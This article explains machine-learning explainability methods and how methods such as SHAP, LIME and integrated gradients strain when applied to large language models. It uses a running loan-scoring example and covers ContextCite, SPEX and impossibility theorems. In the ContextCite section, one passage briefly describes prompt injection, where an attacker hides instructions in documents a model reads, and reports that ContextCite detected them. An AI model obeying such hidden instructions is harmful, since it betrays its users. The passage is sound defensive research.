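# Explaining large language models compared with conventional machine learning: scale, emergent behaviour and in-context learning

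## How were machine-learning models explained before large language models?

Explainability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, why a model gives its outputs. Most of its methods date from a time when a model had one task, such as scoring a loan application, sorting email or labelling a photograph. Large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of adjustable numbers, write open-ended text, and take on new tasks from what the user types. Several assumptions behind the older methods fail for LLMs, and these are easier to identify after seeing the methods applied to a model that suits them.

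A lender's scoring model takes one row of a table with a dozen named columns, such as income, existing loans, missed payments and years in the present job. It outputs one number, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender's analysts fit the model to past loans whose outcomes they know, and after that the columns and the outcome it predicts stay the same. The model is often a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, which adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such trees generally outperform deep neural networks on tables of this kind, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). If an applicant asks why the score was 0.60, the obvious answer is a list of the columns with a number showing how much each contributed.

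### Models that people can read directly

The simplest way to make a model explainable is to choose one that people can understand directly. A linear model multiplies each column of the data by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights fully describe how it makes predictions. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve that an analyst can plot. A small decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions.

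Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Its main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts consult on bail and parole and that takes more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If typists get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

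Rudin argues more broadly that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is largely a myth for structured data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and researchers gained more by reading the model to find and fix faults in the data. Rudin grants that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision.

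It is still somewhat unclear how far the claim holds. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many columns acting jointly. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen readable methods on 216 real datasets. For predicting quantities, they found a stable ranking, with explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression (a search for a compact formula) at the top. For yes-or-no classification they found no stable ranking, and methods that require very sparse models took much longer to train. Their benchmark compared only readable models, so it can't settle whether opaque ones do better, though they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy. For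 loan scoring, at least, a lender has good reason to try the readable model first.

### LIME: query the model and fit a line

Researchers developed post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, for the many lenders and hospitals that already had an opaque model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that the credit-scoring literature mostly studies two of these methods, LIME and SHAP.

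Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. For one applicant $x$ and a model $f$, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Describe the applicant as a row of ones, one per column. A one means that the column keeps the applicant's value; a zero means that some neutral value stands in for it.
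2. Make several thousand altered copies by turning random ones into zeros.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Weight each copy $z$ by its closeness to the applicant, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model $g$ with only a handful of non-zero weights, so as to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

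where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy $z$.

The weights of $g$ are the explanation. The bet is that even a very crooked function looks fairly straight close to one point.

For text, LIME makes the altered copies by removing words from the document. In their best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not show this reliance on headers. LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to query a forest of 1,000 trees 5,000 times, but about ten minutes to explain a large vision network's prediction for one image. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged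 that if the model is highly nonlinear even near $x$, no linear model describes it faithfully there.

### Shapley values: average over every order

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a payoff together, and someone has to divide it fairly. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each player their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the players could arrive. For a model, the players are the columns and the payoff is the score. With $F$ the set of all columns and $v(S)$ the score when only the columns in $S$ are known, column $i$ receives

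$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what column $i$ adds when the columns in $S$ are already included. The fraction is the probability that exactly the columns in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Suppose a loan-scoring model's output has to be attributed to two facts about an applicant, a high income and a large existing loan. The baseline score is 0.30. The high income alone raises it to 0.50, the existing loan alone lowers it to 0.20, and the two together raise it to 0.60.

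| Order | High income adds | Existing loan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then loan | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Loan first, then income | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.30 | 0.00 |

The values add up to 0.30, the distance from the baseline to the final score, as they should. But the loan gets zero even though it changed the score in both orders. It lowered the score by 0.10 for someone on a low income and raised it by 0.10 for a high earner (perhaps because it showed a record of repayment), and averaging cancelled the two. A loan officer would naturally take the zero to mean that the loan made no difference. A list with one number per column can't show this interaction between income and the loan, which is 0.60 − 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.20. Some extensions also score pairs of columns, but a dozen columns make 66 pairs, so the list is no longer short.

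Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into the SHAP method. They showed that LIME and five other techniques all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They proved that, within that form, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output; an absent feature must get zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. LIME can break these conditions because its weights are picked by hand. For example, a linear model fitted to the four loan scores with equal weight on each gives income 0.30 and the loan 0, the same as Shapley, but it scores the applicant at 0.55 instead of the original model's 0.60. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make a LIME-style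 regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

Calculating exact SHAP values requires a sum over every subset of the columns. Twelve columns have 4,096 subsets, which is manageable, but twenty have over a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit at about twenty columns. Above that, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the subsets. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees. This is probably a good part of SHAP's appeal for tabular work, where, according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), it is often the first method practitioners try.

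The model's output when "only the columns in $S$ are known" is harder to define, because a loan scorer usually can't run on a row with the income left blank. The missing value has to be filled in. One option is to draw incomes from the whole population, but this produces applicants who could hardly exist, such as someone with no earnings and an enormous mortgage. The alternative is to draw only from people who resemble the applicant in the known columns, which mixes the model's own behaviour with correlations in the data. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the population draw for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues prefer the matched draw for risk management. When columns are correlated, as income and debt surely are, the two methods give different Shapley values for the same applicant.

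### Integrated gradients: add up slopes along a path

Neural networks have usable gradients, unlike decision trees. The gradient of the output with respect to an input measures how fast the output changes as that input changes slightly. It seems a natural measure of the input's importance, but it can fail where the output has levelled off. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the input appears unimportant even though it accounts for the entire score.

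Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got around this by measuring the slope all the way from a neutral starting point $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline might be a black image or, for text, a zero vector in place of each word. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

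A smooth version of the loan example is $f(a,b) = 0.30 + 0.20a - 0.10b + 0.20ab$, where $a$ (income) and $b$ (loan) run from 0 to 1. Along the straight path, both equal $\alpha$. Income gets an attribution of $\int_0^1 (0.20 + 0.20\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.30$, and the loan gets $\int_0^1 (-0.10 + 0.20\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0$. So integrated gradients, like Shapley values, do not show the interaction.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit evenly because raising either input alone leaves the function at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They also made the stronger claim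 that a few reasonable axioms single out integrated gradients, but there are counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method within a defined class of methods.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the choice of method. If the same applicant is compared with a high earner who has no loan, the starting score is 0.50, the loan gets +0.10 and income gets zero. Neither this attribution nor the earlier one is wrong, because they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, which found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

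### Two distinctions: local or global, faithful or plausible

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give local explanations, which explain one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. The three-rule list is its own global explanation; for an opaque model, an analyst might plot how the average score changes as income rises. An explanation of one kind doesn't provide the other. For example, the existing loan might matter little on average across customers and still decide a particular case. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would have reversed an applicant's decision, such as 1,000 dollars less debt. Rudin makes a related complaint about them, that the smallest change may differ from one person to the next.

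*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works. Testing whether explanations help people therefore doesn't show whether they are faithful.

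Matching the model's predictions doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Because both correlate with race in US data, a second model that uses race could closely match its predictions. The resulting explanation would be "predicted to be arrested because black", even though the first model doesn't use race. Rudin concludes that post-hoc explanations are inaccurate almost by definition, since a perfect one could replace the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that complete faithfulness is probably out of reach, but conclude more mildly that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and which inputs. They also hold readable models to the same standard. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how a network combines words, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast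 doubt on that.

### What a large language model is

An LLM is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. During training, the network learns numbers called parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. When it processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which are different for every input.

Nearly all LLMs use an architecture called the transformer, which first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward blocks add what they compute from each position separately.

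An attention head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can draw on, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula,

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

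where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack up the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and softmax is the step that turns the comparisons into weights. In a model that writes text, each position can draw only on itself and on what came before.

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

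Training begins with pretraining, in which developers use an enormous body of text to adjust the model's parameters so that the token that actually comes next becomes more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which responses are better.

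There are two main ways to apply a language model to a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, which changes the parameters. The result is close to a conventional model, with one task and a short list of possible outputs. In prompting, the user writes the task into the input without changing the parameters, either as an instruction or as a few worked examples, known as demonstrations. A lender could paste an applicant's row of data into a chatbot, add five past cases with their outcomes, and ask whether the applicant will repay.

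Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, organised their survey around these two uses, fine-tuning and prompting, because each had led to different kinds of explanation. The fine-tuned models they covered were mostly medium-sized, with up to about a billion parameters, and the prompted models were larger. They count BERT, a fairly small network from 2018, as an LLM, whereas Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, reserve the term for models with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters.

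The survey by Zhao and colleagues, which Atakishiyev and colleagues describe as the first detailed study of explainability for LLMs, gives an early account of how the problem differs from the one that LIME and SHAP addressed. The most visible difference is scale. LLMs have billions of parameters, so methods that run a model thousands of times require a lot of computation, and nobody can inspect the parts one at a time. The second difference is emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones, although no one trained for them directly. Zhao and colleagues listed their origin as an open problem and allowed that some might be artefacts of test questions that had leaked into the training text. The third is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. A loan scorer computes a repayment score for every applicant,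 whereas what an LLM computes depends on the instructions and demonstrations supplied with the data.

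## Why do the older methods strain when the input is a prompt and the output is text?

A loan-scoring model has named input columns and one numerical output, so an analyst can apply LIME or SHAP to it directly. Suppose the lender instead pastes a page of prose about the applicant into a chatbot, asks whether she will repay, and gets a paragraph back. To attribute that paragraph to the page, the analyst has to choose a number to represent the answer, decide which pieces of the page to score, and find a way to remove a piece without turning the rest into nonsense. These choices can change the scores a lot. Attribution is also harder in practice because the chatbot may answer differently the next time, the lender can't inspect its internals, and a page of text has far more possible subsets than a row of a table.

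### Choosing a number to explain

SHAP subtracts one output from another, which works for numbers such as 0.60 and 0.20 but not for two paragraphs. The easiest text output to turn into a number is a one-word answer. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, a modified trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model had to say whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The sensible answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. To get a number to explain, they subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True".

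For a longer answer, the usual choice is the probability that the model would write the same answer again. This probability is a product with one factor per token, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token of a 300-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Kang and colleagues therefore used the average log-probability per token, which doesn't shrink with length.

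The exact wording can become less likely while the meaning stays the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Their method compares meanings instead, using a second, smaller network to turn each answer into a vector and taking the similarity between the vectors as the score. But the network can place "will repay" and "will not repay" close together because they share most of their words.

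A lender may care more about whether the answer is right. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used accuracy as the output in one experiment, with a model's attention heads as the features and 120 multiple-choice questions on US history as the test. Accuracy requires an answer key, and on a single question it can only be 0 or 1, so it suits questions about a model's general performance better than questions about one applicant. The choice of measure matters most when the chatbot is wrong. A misleading sentence in the prompt makes the original answer more likely and a correct answer less likely, so it gets a positive score when the output is the likelihood of the original answer and a negative score when the output is accuracy.

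### Choosing the pieces of the prompt

Income is one column in a table, but in a prompt it might be half a sentence, or two remarks on different pages. Kang and colleagues used single words as features for film reviews and whole sentences for questions about Wikipedia articles. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) mostly used sentences but pointed out that the units could also be documents, paragraphs or words.

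Small units make the scores more precise but harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues show that in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a method that scores single words gives "never" and "fails" positive scores, although each word sounds negative alone and only the pair is praise. Scoring whole sentences avoids this problem but doesn't show which words mattered. A compromise is to score paragraphs first and then look more closely at the important ones. Kang and colleagues mention two earlier methods of this kind, by Enouen and colleagues and by Paes and colleagues.

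Anything that stays in place throughout the analysis gets no score. In the trolley test, the researchers varied the words of the story but always kept the final question and the instruction to answer with one word. ContextCite removes parts of the supplied documents but leaves the user's question unchanged. Commercial chatbots usually also receive a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text. It may have a large effect on the answer, but a lender who can't edit it can't measure that effect.

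### Hiding a word changes the text

SHAP can fill in a missing income from other applicants, but there is no obvious equivalent for a word. Kang and colleagues replaced hidden words with a placeholder token, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the hidden sentences. Deleting a sentence usually leaves a readable article, although a later "she" may lose its referent. Placeholders scattered through a sentence are stranger input. BERT-type models were at least pretrained on something similar, because their task was to fill in hidden words, but the ordinary text used to train a chatbot contains little like it.

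Methods that hide each word with a probability of one half nearly always leave between 170 and 230 words of a 400-word review. The explanation then describes how the model behaves on half-erased reviews, which may not be how it behaves on the original or a slightly edited version. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which was meant to prevent this, but hardly any random copies of a long text are close, so most contribute almost nothing to the explanation.

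Rauba and colleagues avoid leaving gaps in the prompt by replacing a token with one of its nearest neighbours, meaning tokens with similar vectors, so the prompt stays roughly grammatical. This measures how the answer responds to a small change in the word rather than what the word's presence contributed.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over all the tokens that could have stood in the same place. For a prompt $p$, a response $r$ and the token at position $\mu$, the score is

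$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} \Pr(t \mid \text{rest of } p)\,\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)}.$$

The numerator is the probability of the response given the real prompt. The denominator is its average probability over possible replacements $t$, weighted by how likely the model finds each one in that place. This is the text version of drawing a missing income only from applicants who resemble this one, and it has a similar drawback. If the page mentions the applicant's income twice, each mention is almost certain given the other. The original token then gets almost all the weight in the average, so both mentions score close to zero even if income decided the answer. The sum also has one term for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, which is too few to tell how well it works in general.

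### Answers that vary from run to run

A loan scorer gives the same applicant the same score every time, but a chatbot normally draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) works out how this randomness affects the conditions that are supposed to uniquely determine Shapley values.

The first rule to fail is that the values add up to the total change in the output, which game theorists call efficiency. The proof of this rule relies on terms cancelling. In the loan example, the score with income alone, 0.50, appears twice, with a plus sign when income joins an empty set and a minus sign when the loan joins income. If the model has to answer afresh each time, the second score might be 0.54. Income still gets 0.30, but the loan gets −0.02 instead of zero, so the values add up to 0.28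 instead of 0.30.

Naudot and colleagues show that two other rules still hold, but only conditionally. A feature gets zero if adding it never changes the observed output, and two features get equal values if their observed effects are equal everywhere. When answers are random, though, adding even an irrelevant word will coincide with some change in the output, so the word can get a non-zero score without violating the first rule.

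Their remedy is to store the first answer for each subset and reuse it whenever that subset comes up again. This restores all the rules and, with ten features, cuts the number of calls to the model from 10,240 to 1,024. However, users may think the model is more consistent than it is. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but doesn't restore the sum, because two averages for the same subset will still differ a little. An analyst could store the averages, but that would take several times as many calls as storing single answers.

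They also tried two versions that need less computation. One removes one feature at a time from the full prompt, and the other computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the list of features. Both break the rule about the total, and the sliding window can also give different values to two features with identical roles. They tested all the versions on GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's interface, with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for a likely disease. The version with stored answers stayed closest to the standard calculation, and removing one symptom at a time gave the most erratic results.

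Methods such as ContextCite and SPEX avoid the randomness of sampling by using the probability of a fixed answer, which is the same each time apart from small numerical differences. But if a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs.

### Models behind an interface

Integrated gradients depends on slopes that only someone with the model's parameters can compute, but most people use the leading models through a chatbot or a paid programming interface that accepts and returns text. Some interfaces also return the log-probabilities of a few tokens, which Kang and colleagues used to analyse GPT-4o mini. The method of Shilpika and colleagues requires the probability of every token in the prompt and the response. They note that these probabilities are easy to get when the model runs on one's own computer,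 but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface.

When a model returns only text, the analyst has to sample its answers. Rauba and colleagues first collect several answers to the original prompt and measure how similar they are to each other. Then they swap one token, collect more answers and measure how similar these are to the originals. If the second set of similarities is clearly lower than the first, the token matters, and a statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. In one of their examples, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person asking, which would be a reason to investigate further. They illustrate the method but don't compare it with others, so it is hard to say how often the highlighted tokens are the right ones. The method also needs many answers. A 200-token prompt with three swaps per token and 20 answers per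 swap takes 12,000.

### How many times must the model run?

A prompt with 100 sentences has $2^{100}$ subsets, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Most of them may not matter if the output depends on single sentences and small groups, but 79,375,496 subsets still have five sentences or fewer. The table gives the time for each approach, assuming one call takes one second.

| Approach, for about 100 features | Model calls | Time at one second per call |
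|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 | 32 seconds |
| Remove each feature once | 101 | under 2 minutes |
| ProxySPEX, interactions up to order five | about 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| SPEX, interactions up to order five | about 20,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Every subset of five or fewer | 79 million | 2.5 years |
| Every subset | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{22}$ years |

The figure of 20,000 calls for SPEX comes from Butler and colleagues. In the original SPEX experiments, inputs of 93 to 215 features required between 1,968 and 31,488 calls, depending on how many interactions the researchers allowed for. The calls can run in parallel, so a lender with enough hardware could have the result in minutes, but would still pay for every call.

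Scoring a fixed answer takes a single pass through the network, so one second per call is a fair guess. Writing a new answer takes one pass per token, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. At one minute per call, the 20,000 calls would take about two weeks. Naudot and colleagues single out reasoning models as a growing difficulty for attribution.

### ContextCite: a linear model over sentences

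ContextCite works much like LIME, with sentences in place of columns, except that all the altered copies count equally. Each copy of the source documents lacks about half the sentences, and the output is the probability $p$ that the language model gives to one statement in its answer. Because a probability can't go below zero or above one, the linear model predicts $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no such limits.

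In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 98 sentences with only 32 calls to the model. They used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalises non-zero weights and so favours solutions with few of them. Ordinary regression would have needed more calls, because it requires at least as many measurements as unknown weights. The LASSO works with fewer because usually only a few sentences matter. Even in long documents, there were generally only a handful whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more, the threshold they used for relevance.

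Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that caused a statement from sentences that support it. The citations that chatbots print after their claims point to supporting sentences. If a chatbot misreads "she missed no payments" and reports missed payments, no sentence on the page supports the claim, but ContextCite should still point to the sentence the chatbot misread. If the claim came from the training data, no sentence should score highly. Because it looks for causes, ContextCite is also useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In tests of two kinds of attack, the hidden instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

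ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which have about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Adding up attention weights did nearly as well on the Llama model but poorly on Phi-3-mini. One limit is that ContextCite scores each statement with the earlier part of the answer held fixed. If the applicant's income led the chatbot to write "she will repay", and the next sentence only elaborates on that prediction, income may receive a low score for the second sentence.

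### SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding words that act together

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that a linear model is often quite faithful. Kang and colleagues are less satisfied with linear models because of cases like "never fails", and their method SPEX looks for groups of words whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. To describe these groups they use a Fourier transform, which rewrites the table of scores as one coefficient for every subset of features. If $f(S)$ is the score when only the $n$ features in $S$'s full list that belong to $S$ are visible, the coefficient of the subset $T$ is

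$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S).$$

In the loan example, the scores are 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.60, so the coefficient of the empty set is their average, 0.40. The coefficient is −0.15 for income (the minus sign is a convention of the formula), zero for the loan and 0.05 for the pair. SHAP's list left out the pair's coefficient, which is a quarter of the 0.20 interaction between income and the loan.

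SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying every subset. It chooses which words to hide according to an error-correcting code, of the kind that lets a receiver repair a garbled message, and then decodes the important subsets from the pattern of scores. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many calls, because it uses a conventional model as a go-between:

1. Hide random sets of words from the prompt, with a placeholder in each gap.
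2. Run the LLM on each altered copy and record the score.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees, the same type of model as the lender's scorer, to predict the score from which words are visible.
4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients from the trees. At each split, the average of the two branches goes to subsets without the splitting word, and half of their difference goes to subsets with it. About 200 of the largest coefficients are enough.
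5. If it improves the predictions, refit these coefficients to the recorded scores.

The trees are a good match because a tree splits on one word at a time. It can easily find the pair "never fails" if "never" alone makes some difference, but a pair whose words have no effect separately is hard to find. Butler and colleagues therefore checked whether important groups contain smaller important groups. When they removed one word at a time from the groups with the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. The evidence for this hierarchy comes from 20 samples each of film reviews and captioned images, analysed with two small models that don't write text. In simulations without a hierarchy, the trees did badly.

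Both methods measure faithfulness by how well the explanation $\hat f$ predicts the model's score when random words are missing:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(\hat f(S) - f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(f(S) - \bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score. A perfect explanation gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. In the loan example, the best linear model gets 0.90. SHAP gets 0.80, because its values have to match the scores exactly when both facts are missing and when both are present, which makes it less accurate in between.

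The difference is much larger on long texts. These are some of the averages Kang and colleagues report. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP contains questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
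| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

A score below zero is worse than always guessing the average, but SHAP's result is partly due to the test. Suppose a review repeats its verdict so often that any half of it produces the model's full output. Shapley values have to add up to the rise in output from the empty review to the whole one, so they predict about half that rise for a half-hidden review, and almost every random copy is about half hidden. Kang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since Shapley values are designed to add up to the full output, not to predict the effect of random gaps. Still, SHAP values will badly mislead anyone who uses them to predict what happens when words are removed from a long text.

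The gain over linear methods is more modest. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, and that removing the words it picked out changed the output over 20% more. It ran about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on images, a smaller saving than the reduction in calls. On DROP, even SPEX accounts for only about half of the variation in the scores.

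The trolley puzzle illustrates what the extra information adds. SHAP gave its most negative scores for GPT-4o mini to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model had recognised the famous puzzle and given the usual answer. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which got the puzzle right 11.8% of the time, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence. That sentence warns that pulling the lever may strain you, so it should favour the correct answer. Removing it raised accuracy to 20.8%, which supports the explanation, though only on a single puzzle.

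Nearly all of these tests used small models. The film-review tests used DistilBERT, with about 66 million parameters, and the image tests used CLIP, with about 150 million. For the question-answering tasks, the main text of *ProxySPEX* lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with 3 billion. Larger models plausibly also depend on a few small groups of words, but these experiments can't confirm it.

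### An impossibility theorem

Computing attribution scores faster doesn't help if analysts can't use them to answer their question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing on questions about small changes, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score, unless the analyst knows more about the model.

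The theorem covers every method that is both complete, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, and linear. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately when the model just adds up separate functions of the features. The idea is easiest to see for a model whose only input is income. Completeness then leaves no choice, and income must get

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 0.60 and the average is 0.30, income gets +0.30. But the curve could be rising or falling at the applicant's income, and as long as those two numbers stay the same, so does the attribution. A positive value doesn't mean that more income would help, and a value of zero doesn't mean that income is irrelevant.

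For the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine someone who looks at the attribution and has to decide between two behaviours near $x$, say rising and falling. The test's specificity is how often it correctly accepts the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is how often it correctly detects the second, each for the least favourable model. They proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

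A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of $x$, and that the class of models is flexible enough for behaviour to change away from $x$, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near $x$ and any attribution, there is a model that has both.

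We can't tell from a worst-case theorem how often the problem arises in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the attribution can have the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images no method beat guessing by much.

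Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which is not complete, gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes. A defender of SHAP can also argue that it correctly divides up the distance from a baseline and was never meant to predict small changes. That seems correct, but people routinely use SHAP to predict small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

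*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the earlier theorem for leaving no clear way forward. It gives its own impossibility result, which needs only simple functions with one group of correlated features, and shows that attribution to groups of features can succeed where attribution to single features fails. Groups are a natural idea for text, as "never fails" shows, but someone still has to find them.

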